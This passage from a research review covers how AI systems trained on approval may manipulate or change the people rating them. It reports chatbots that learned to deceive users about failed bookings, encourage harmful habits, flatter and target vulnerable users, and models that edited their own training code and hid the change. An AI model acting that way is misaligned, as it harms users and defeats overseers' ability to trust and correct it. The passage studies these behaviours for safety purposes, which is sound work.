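Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to the real-time rule, since they add up clicks, and each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The rule is flawed because a system can gain by accepting slightly lower ratings now to change the user into someone who will give higher ratings later. In one of their examples, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once exposure has made him a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over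 three rounds, exposing him every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone every time scores 30.

The real-time rule can even pick a policy that is second best by every set of ratings. Suppose the reader always prefers careful reports to angry ones, but one angry report makes her less demanding, so that her rating for careful reports rises from 6 to 10 and her rating for angry ones from 4 to 9. She would choose five careful reports both before and after the change. But five careful reports total only 30 (5 × 6) under the real-time rule, while one angry report followed by four careful ones totals 44 (4 + 4 × 10).

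One argument for the final rule is that people often understand their lives better in retrospect. This is plausible when they have learned something, but the rule treats all changes in a person alike, including those the system caused by manipulation. Even if there is only one step, a system that can convert Bob in that step has an incentive to do so, because only the converted Bob's rating counts. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF for language models, in which raters compare answers after reading them, when the answers have already affected the raters. They acknowledge that all these comparisons with real training methods depend on simplifying assumptions.

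Judging the system by the person's initial ratings seems safer, since it gets no credit for changing the person's mind. Developers do something similar when they learn a reward model once and then train against it. But this can lock people into old opinions. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, and he later recovers, the policy with the highest reward is to convert him again. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one.

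The initial rule can even reward a system for changing someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek dreams of being a poet. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, and his initial ratings favor doing so. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and rates every further day −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his present ratings don't count. The assistant's best policy would be the same however low those ratings were.

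They also imagine a human player and a robot making soup together in a cooking game. Each soup needs three onions and one plate. The player enjoys some jobs more than others, and doing a job makes him like it more. If he starts out caring only about plates, the robot has reason to get in his way under all three rules. Under the real-time or final rule, it has reason to block the plates until he gives up and carries onions, since three onions per soup offer more enjoyment than one plate. Under the initial rule, it has reason to keep him away from the onions, even when carrying one would help the team, in case he starts to enjoy it.

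The natural shifts rule allows for the fact that people change without AI. But under this rule an AI gets no credit for improving on that natural development, and the rule doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant, he would have kept dreaming of poetry, so his natural ratings are the same as his initial ones.

The constrained real-time rule solves the problem by banning influence, but the ban rules out most of what the system could do. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing was the only policy the rule allowed. People use tutors and therapists partly because they want to change, and an AI system in either role would struggle to obey such a ban.

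Privileging one set of ratings, such as those the person would give if she were better informed, avoids the ban, but someone still has to choose the set. The system may also lead her away from the chosen set, as happens to Derek if his ambition is what counts.

The last rule, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal for permitting some influence without deciding which self is right. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as high as inaction under every set of ratings the person could come to have. The system must choose one of these policies, and no other policy among them may score at least as high under every set of ratings and higher under at least one. A language course could pass if Anna would be glad of it whether or not she fell in love with the language.

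For Bob, inaction is the only policy that passes, since his original self objects to any exposure. The news example also shows that the verdict depends heavily on what counts as inaction. If the reader would otherwise get careful reports from another newspaper, a policy has to score at least 30 by her original ratings. Only a policy of five careful reports does, so any angry report is ruled out. If she would otherwise get no news, worth 0 to her, then five careful reports and five angry ones both pass. Neither beats the other, because the original reader prefers the first and the changed reader prefers the second. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and think this is a reason for more caution in settings where it is.

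### Identical numbers, opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues use the example of Diana to argue that even a cleverer rule would not avoid all these failures. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. If nudged, she gains energy and then rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

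Diana's case has the same numbers, available actions and effects as Bob's. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the other system to convert Bob. If they are right, any rule that uses only this information must get at least one of the two cases wrong.

One reply is that the model leaves out important facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues agree that a fuller description might separate the cases, but they doubt that developers could supply one for every situation a system will meet. On social media, almost any choice of what to show a user may affect her hobbies, travel plans or politics. Still, the reply identifies an important gap, because Diana and Bob differ in how and why their ratings change, and a list of the ratings doesn't include that.

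The model also limits what people can object to. Its reward functions rate actions, not changes from one reward function to another, so the reader has no direct way to report that she doesn't want to become an angry person. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences. But this would not be enough under the real-time rule, because a loss that counts once will eventually be smaller than a benefit that counts every day. Suppose she counts becoming an angry reader as a single loss of 15 points. Over five rounds, the angry policy then earns 40 − 15 = 25, less than the 30 from careful reports. Over seven rounds, it earns 58 − 15 = 43, more than the 42 from careful reports.

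Each of these small, invented examples shows that a rule can fail, but not how often it would. But better data would not remove the difficulty, because the examples already assume a system that knows every reward function the person could have and how each arises.

Christiano's definition would be more precise if it specified when to assess "what H wants", but a system could then satisfy it while treating Bob or Derek badly. This is another reason to read the definition in light of his comparison with a human assistant. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. People often help a friend whose wishes are changing, in ways that most of us find acceptable, without any theory of which of the friend's selves should count.

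### Looking less far ahead

One remedy is to make the system short-sighted, so that it considers only the next rating. In the news example, going by the ratings she gives at each moment, the angry policy earns 9*n* − 5 points over *n* rounds and the careful policy earns 6*n*. The angry policy therefore scores lower if the service looks one round ahead (4 against 6) but higher if it looks two rounds ahead (13 against 12).

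Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases like this one, where the person has two possible reward functions and the change is predictable and permanent. If her average rating after the change can be higher than the best average available without it, a system following the real-time rule has an incentive to change her, provided its planning horizon is long enough. A short horizon during training also prevents a system from learning any form of influence that takes more steps than the horizon covers.

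A short planning horizon doesn't prevent harmful influence that raises a system's reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, increases clicks at first but later makes users trust the recommendations less. A system with a short horizon will recommend it, while one with a longer horizon can account for the lost trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A short horizon may also make an AI system much less useful, since people often want one because it can plan.

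*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to keep some of the benefits of planning. Developers train the system on one step at a time, and the reward for each step is the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An editor might give the careful report 2 extra points and take 3 away from the angry one because she expects the angry one to make readers angrier. The system then has no reason to learn a long plan that the editor doesn't understand, because carrying it out would bring no extra approval.

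The drawback is that the system can look ahead only as well as its overseer can. *MONA* claims to replace multi-step reward hacking with single-step reward hacking, which should be easier to deal with. That helps if the danger is a slow campaign to change readers' tastes. It offers less protection when a single persuasive report can change the editor's mind, and the editor's own standards may still drift over the years.

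### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Before building a system, developers would like to know whether it could gain by changing the people who rate it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to work out what a system has an incentive to observe or control from a causal diagram of its situation. The diagram has separate nodes for the system's decisions, its reward and other relevant facts. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its reward.

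In the news example, one path runs from the report directly to the reader's rating of it. A second path, which is the warning sign, runs from the report to her tastes and then to her later ratings.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) used causal influence diagrams to study systems that interfere with their own rewards, including the feedback that trains the reward function. They imagine an agent that is supposed to learn whether its user wants rocks or diamonds, but finds that it can get more reward by altering its reward function and avoiding correction. One remedy is to have the agent judge every future outcome by its present reward function. The agent then gains nothing by changing the function later, so the diagram no longer contains a path from that change to reward.

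The method can prove only that an incentive is absent, because an arrow means that one thing may affect another. The reader's tastes might not respond to the reports at all. Even a proof of absence doesn't rule out a bad outcome. Judging by the present reward function, a version of the initial rule, still leads to Derek's unhappy career. His assistant doesn't need to change his preferences to succeed. Its goal is for him to become a poet, and his disgust with poetry is a side effect.

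Applying the remedy to people raises a further problem. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward function in the machine from the one its designers intended, and tampering makes the two differ. But when a reader's tastes change, there may be no correct set of ratings, separate from the reader's old and new ones, that would show whether the change was a corruption or an improvement.

The diagram is also hard to draw. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that nobody has a clean way to separate a person's preferences from her beliefs, though each may need its own node. They also distinguish between removing an incentive, for example by limiting what the system can do to people, and hiding it, by training the system as if its actions had no effect on some part of the user's mind.

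### Ignoring effects that run through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a general method of the hiding kind. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are an example. They aim to give the system no reason to control those beliefs, rather than specify which ones a reader ought to have.

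To do this, they score each action by its effect on the reward along every path except those that run through the delicate part. In slightly simplified notation, the score of an action *a* is

average reward if the system does *a*, but *Z* is as it would have been under *ā*,

where *Z* is the delicate part and *ā* is a default action. Suppose the reader's tastes are delicate and the default is a careful report. The service then scores five angry reports by the tastes she would have had after five careful ones. They get 20, careful reports get 30, and the incentive to make her angry has gone.

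Farquhar and colleagues test such an agent in a small simulated world where it has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects the 10 points. An agent trained by their method takes the long path. When they make it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path. The agent responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but doesn't deliberately cause them. But its reward gives it no reason to help the person out of the water.

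They also tested the method on simulated users who became more interested in whatever topics a recommender system showed them. The method made users' tastes change less, with little loss of accuracy, but they still changed. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people their favourite topics, which strengthens those interests whether or not the recommender has an incentive to strengthen them.

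Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, since people already hear arguments from many directions. But they also describe a user who happens to be most interested in content that would radicalise him. A system that merely gave him what he found interesting would radicalise him without aiming to. The system that gradually turned the Italian teacher towards television also did harm unintentionally.

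The method has other drawbacks. Developers have to estimate what the person would have been like under the default action. Except for effects over a single step, they cannot do this from experiments alone and need a simulation or further assumptions. Somebody must also decide which parts of a person are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues recognise as a complicated ethical question. For example, if the developers of an AI tutor count a pupil's understanding of algebra as delicate, the tutor has no incentive to teach her algebra.

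### When the data come from people the system has changed

After releasing a system, developers often collect new ratings and retrain it on them. If the system has changed the raters, it is learning partly from its own effects. Researchers study such loops as performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of related work, describes its subject as predictions that influence the outcomes they aim to predict. For example, if a traffic app forecasts that a road will be empty, drivers may choose that road and fill it.

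The framework distinguishes two goals for a model with parameters φ. Let *D*(φ) be the data that result when people use the model.

- φ is performatively optimal if its average error on *D*(φ) is as low as any model's average error on the data that model would itself produce.
- φ is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on *D*(φ). Retraining on those data then gives back the same model.

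*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies this to a process in which developers repeatedly retrain a reward model on answers from the latest language model. By a theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, the process settles quickly on a single stable reward model if three conditions hold. Two concern the mathematical shape of the error, and the third is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers people see. According to the paper, this convergence is not guaranteed in RLHF.

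The news example shows what can happen when the third condition fails. Suppose the service predicts the reader's ratings and always sends the kind of report with the higher prediction. If it predicts 6 for careful reports and 4 for angry ones, it sends careful reports, and her ratings stay at 6 and 4. If it predicts 3 and 9, it sends angry reports. Her first rating will differ from the prediction, but after that her ratings are 3 and 9, as predicted. When the two predictions are nearly equal, a slight change in them can move her from one outcome to the other. Both models are stable, and both predict her ratings perfectly once her tastes have settled, so neither stability nor accuracy gives a reason to prefer her original tastes to her new ones.

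Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that short-sightedness can make retraining go wrong. In their model, the language model's answers become the data for the next reward model. They prove that a system which took this into account would maximise

current score + effect of the answer on the scores the retrained reward model will give.

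Standard methods leave out the second term. The language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error, especially if the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. They add a penalty that approximates the missing term, and report that it prevented the collapse in simulations and in training a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B.

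This result is compatible with the advice to make systems look less far ahead, because the two make different assumptions about people. Gauthier and colleagues assume a true standard that never changes. Retraining on new feedback based on that standard can expose overrated answers, so a system that looks ahead has less reason to produce them. The news reader has no such fixed standard. A service that looks ahead will find that angry reports raise her future ratings, and new feedback will confirm it. Foresight is therefore dangerous when the system can change the person giving the feedback.

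Großmann calls the second possibility "performative target shift". He suggests, for example, that if people spend a lot of time with AI systems, society may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own. The public would then judge later systems by a standard that earlier ones had helped to create.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that there is an untouched original standard to protect. They review evidence that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In a well-known experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. People's apparent preferences also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The news reader's original 6 and 4 might have been different if the service had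 asked another question. This makes the initial rule harder to apply, but it hardly shows that all influences on a preference are equally acceptable.

Kanwal and Tran propose that developers stop treating alignment as satisfying preferences and instead govern how AI systems affect the way preferences develop. They say changes in preferences should be coherent, grounded in good evidence, free of manipulation and empowering, and that people should endorse them on reflection. These criteria use information about how and why someone changed, which Carroll and colleagues' numbers don't include, so they could distinguish Bob from Diana. They would also count against the angry reports if those reports were false. But suppose the reports are true, and the changed reader thinks her anger is the right response to injustice, while her earlier self would have thought it ugly. To apply the endorsement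 test, developers would then have to decide which reader should do the reflecting.

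## Does training on approval teach AI systems to influence people?

The news service in the last section already had information about how angry reports would change its reader, but a language model starts training without such information. It will learn to influence people only if it happens to try a kind of influence that raises its ratings, and only experiments can show whether this happens.

Companies have practical reasons to train on the approval of ordinary users as well as paid raters. Users' thumbs-up clicks are free, and people who like a chatbot tend to use it more. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated what a chatbot might learn from such clicks.

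### Four kinds of conversation

A language model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, simulated every user in this experiment and rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. The chatbot also started as a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Another model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
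|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants encouragement to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and only the chatbot can see the error | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
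| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In each round of training, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, which roughly imitates thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Harmful behaviour appeared or increased in every setting within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling her pharmacy's medicines to pay for more. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and explained how to hide the missing stock. Models from the Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

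The researchers designed the experiment so that harmful answers earned good ratings. In the advice setting, for instance, users who did the harmful thing enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, as is a booking tool that always fails. Their experiment shows that if people approve of harmful answers, a simple training method can find those answers and overcome a model's earlier safety training, but it can't show how often this would happen when training on real users.

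### Singling out the users who can be swayed

Many real people with a gambling problem would not approve of a therapist who urged them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

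Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Training favours this because treating the two groups differently earns higher ratings. Suppose, for example, that gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 3, while the others rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8.

| Policy | Average rating when 2% of users are gameable |
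|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
| Give everyone sound advice | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.90 |
| Encourage only gameable users | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 |

Targeting users whose feedback can be gamed gets a chatbot only slightly more approval than treating everyone well, but training reinforces even small improvements. A developer who looked only at average approval would see a slight increase.

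The chatbot also learned to target gameable users without being told they were gullible. In another version of the experiment, half the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

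They also gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. With the invented ratings above, encouragement has the higher expected rating whenever a user is more likely than not to be gameable, so the chatbot will sometimes guess wrong and harm people who would have preferred good advice.

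### Remedies that only partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data.

They then had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. They gave GPT-4o-mini a general instruction, a set of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

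In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings. Instead, the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this behaviour, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see errors and that hiding an error was deceptive.

The researchers also ran public tests of sycophancy and toxic language on the trained chatbots. The chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and there was no difference when only 2% of users had been gameable. Adding safety examples improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on these tests could have concluded that the examples had fixed the problem.

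### Do raters prefer flattery?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They also backed down under mild pressure. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

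Developers had trained all five assistants partly on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in people's ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset that records which of two answers people preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature mattered:

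probability that people prefer A to B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if there is no difference. The weight αᵢ measures how much that feature affects people's choices, and σ converts the total into a probability.

Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which answers people chose, although people also favoured truthful answers. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Both people and reward models trained on such choices sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

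In another test, the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of many answers. They got more truthful answers when they first gave the model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The reward model could apparently distinguish more truthful answers from the ones it normally scored highest.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often appropriate, because users are often right. The researchers, most of them at Meta, define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, where a model accepts something it ought to correct, qualify or resist. They examined people's choices in three datasets, including hh-rlhf.

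| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | No difference | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often in the first two datasets, but hardly more often in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, but there were important exceptions. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap between how often they preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one was 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the gap was slightly negative.

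These results make it less likely that raters simply like flattery. But a model could still learn the wrong lesson from reasonable choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if most users in the data are right, a model may learn that agreeing with users earns a reward, and then agree with users who are wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

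OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how it used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the clicks had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this was common.

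None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

Testing the update on users was not an independent check, because OpenAI judged the results partly by the same kind of clicks it had used in training. A model that had learned in training to please users at their expense would probably do well on that test.

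This episode provides evidence from real users, which Williams and colleagues did not have. It supports the claim that training on users' approval can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show how much the clicks contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once. It also doesn't show that the model treated vulnerable users differently.

### Has sycophancy fallen?

It is unclear from the available measurements whether sycophancy has fallen since then. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, the newest from early 2026, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. An AI grader classified each answer as sycophantic or not, matching human judgements about 92% of the time.

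The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Sycophancy is evidently avoidable on this test, but some newer models are still very sycophantic. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newest in the study, agreed inappropriately 24.3% of the time, compared with an average of 21.4% for the other 13.

These figures aren't comparable with the 98% for Claude 1.3, because that test measured something different. To find a trend, researchers would have to give the same test to successive generations of models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed their study to compare the effects of different contexts instead. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed the results.

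Most consistently, they found that models become more sycophantic when they know something about the user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone very different had no clear effect on average, so extra text alone doesn't explain the increase.

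These users were also fictional, and the researchers did not train the models to exploit them. But the results show that existing models use personal information in a way that could make it easier for training to produce the targeting Williams and colleagues found. The chatbots in that study that learned to target users looked normal on standard tests, so a low average rate of sycophancy would not rule out serious harm to a small group of users.

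### Other explanations

Language models learn from text written by people, who often flatter and manipulate one another. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model could learn to manipulate people by imitating this text, without being rewarded for it. This may explain some sycophancy. In the politics setting, for example, the chatbot already agreed with users a great deal before its new training began.

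But imitation doesn't explain how the chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red to gamble. Ordinary text seems unlikely to teach a model that these users, unlike those who like blue, want such encouragement. The chatbot learned from the ratings which users to encourage, though it had probably already learned how to encourage people from human writing.

Poor instructions to evaluators are another possible cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values as likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had an AI model write grading instructions for each. One set of instructions rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small model separately on each set, with another AI model as the grader.

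After training, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with these instructions, 37.9% with neutral ones and 36.9% with instructions that emphasised the opposite of each value. The differences were small but consistent across all 20 pairs of opposing instructions. When the researchers instead chose 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions. Better instructions might therefore reduce sycophancy when developers control the grading. They are less useful when the reward comes from users, who can click thumbs-up for any reason.

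The evidence for lasting changes in what people want is much weaker. In Williams and colleagues' main experiments, the chatbot had only one or two turns per conversation, so it wasn't rewarded for gradually changing someone's tastes. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and didn't produce much more harmful behaviour.

They therefore call their finding "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from tampering, which would involve a deeper and more lasting change in the user. The therapy chatbot exploits some users' existing tendency to reward harmful encouragement. The advice setting comes closer to changing the user, because the chatbot persuades users to do something that affects their later ratings, but the effect only has to last until the conversation ends.

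In 2022, Carroll and others used simulations of recommender systems to compare changes in users' preferences with an estimate of how those preferences would have changed without a recommender. Williams and colleagues cite this work as evidence that recommenders can acquire incentives to influence their users.

Flattery, like clickbait, can be rewarded immediately. OpenAI said in its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that users later regret, but it could also give a system the same reason the news service had to change what satisfies users.

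### A habit or an aim?

Under Christiano's definition, a chatbot that encouraged someone to smoke because it had misunderstood the risks could still be aligned. But a misunderstanding doesn't convincingly explain the colour experiment, because the chatbot would then have made the same mistake with users who preferred blue. The targeting doesn't prove that the chatbot was trying to win approval either, since training may just have given it a habit of encouraging people who like red.

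Williams and colleagues looked for evidence of intent by asking a trained therapy chatbot to reason in a private scratchpad before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. It rarely gave an openly harmful motive. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people, who can find elaborate justifications for what they already want to do. As with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the written reasoning may not show what caused the behaviour.

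In the booking setting, the filter had removed successful lies from the good examples but left many attempts to discourage booking. Training on the remaining examples could produce the chatbot's new tactic even if the chatbot had no information about the filter, so the change may not have been a deliberate attempt to get around it.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether models rewarded for some kinds of cheating would also cheat in ways they weren't trained to. Researchers trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with political flattery. They then gave the models access to a copy of their own training code, which the models had not been trained to alter. The models changed the code to increase their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these they also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful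 never changed the code to increase its reward in 100,000 trials.

Training the models not to be sycophantic greatly reduced this tampering but did not eliminate it, so the models had learned something broader than how to flatter people. However, the researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty and told the models that they were in training. And because the models tampered with computer code, the experiment doesn't show that flattery leads to attempts to change what people value.

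Carroll and colleagues define an AI system's intent without assuming it has a human-like mind. A system intends to influence someone if we can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about how that influence would serve some objective. One possible test is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. For instance, researchers could tell the therapy chatbot that a user who likes red gives low ratings to anyone who encourages his gambling. A chatbot trying to win approval should stop encouraging him without further training, while one that had only learned a habit might continue.

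## How far do AI systems change what people believe and judge?

Language models played the users who rewarded a therapy chatbot for encouraging them to gamble. Only studies of people can show whether AI systems also influence real users, and if so, how strongly and for how long.

Such influence can change people's beliefs, their values, or the standards by which they evaluate a system. In the example of the valley, the news summaries might convince the residents that no rare birds live in the marsh, or make them care less about birds. Or the residents might start to judge the water system by their bills alone and stop asking what it does to the valley. The difference matters for the definitions because a resident with a false belief may find out about the birds and withdraw her approval, while one whose values or standard have changed may learn the same facts and go on approving.

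### Writing assistants with an opinion

Many email programs and word processors suggest how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such suggestions can change what the writer thinks. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others were split into two groups and given a GPT-3-based assistant whose suggestions they could accept or ignore. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good when helping one group and bad when helping the other.

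People with an assistant argued for the side it favoured about twice as often as people who wrote alone. Some probably accepted suggestions to save time, but the difference was still noticeable among those who spent four to six minutes on the task. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Psychologists usually call effects of this size small.

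Few people noticed the slant. Among those who probably agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. At the end, the researchers asked people what they had thought before the task, and found that the assistant had affected these recollections too, by 0.14 standard deviations. A developer who wanted to judge a system by its users' original opinions would therefore have to record those opinions before the users tried it.

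The researchers deliberately made the slant strong and chose a question few people have firm views on, so an accidental slant on a more familiar question might shift opinions less. They surveyed people in the same session, so it is unknown whether the shift lasted beyond it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) cites a later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others reporting that biased autocomplete suggestions shift attitudes on societal issues.

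### Persuasion in conversation

A writing assistant influences people without addressing them, but AI systems can also be instructed to change people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied such systems in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

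The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Most later tried again after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
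|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

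Most of this advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI gave. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But with only 13 averages, the cause could be something else that rises with the number of claims.

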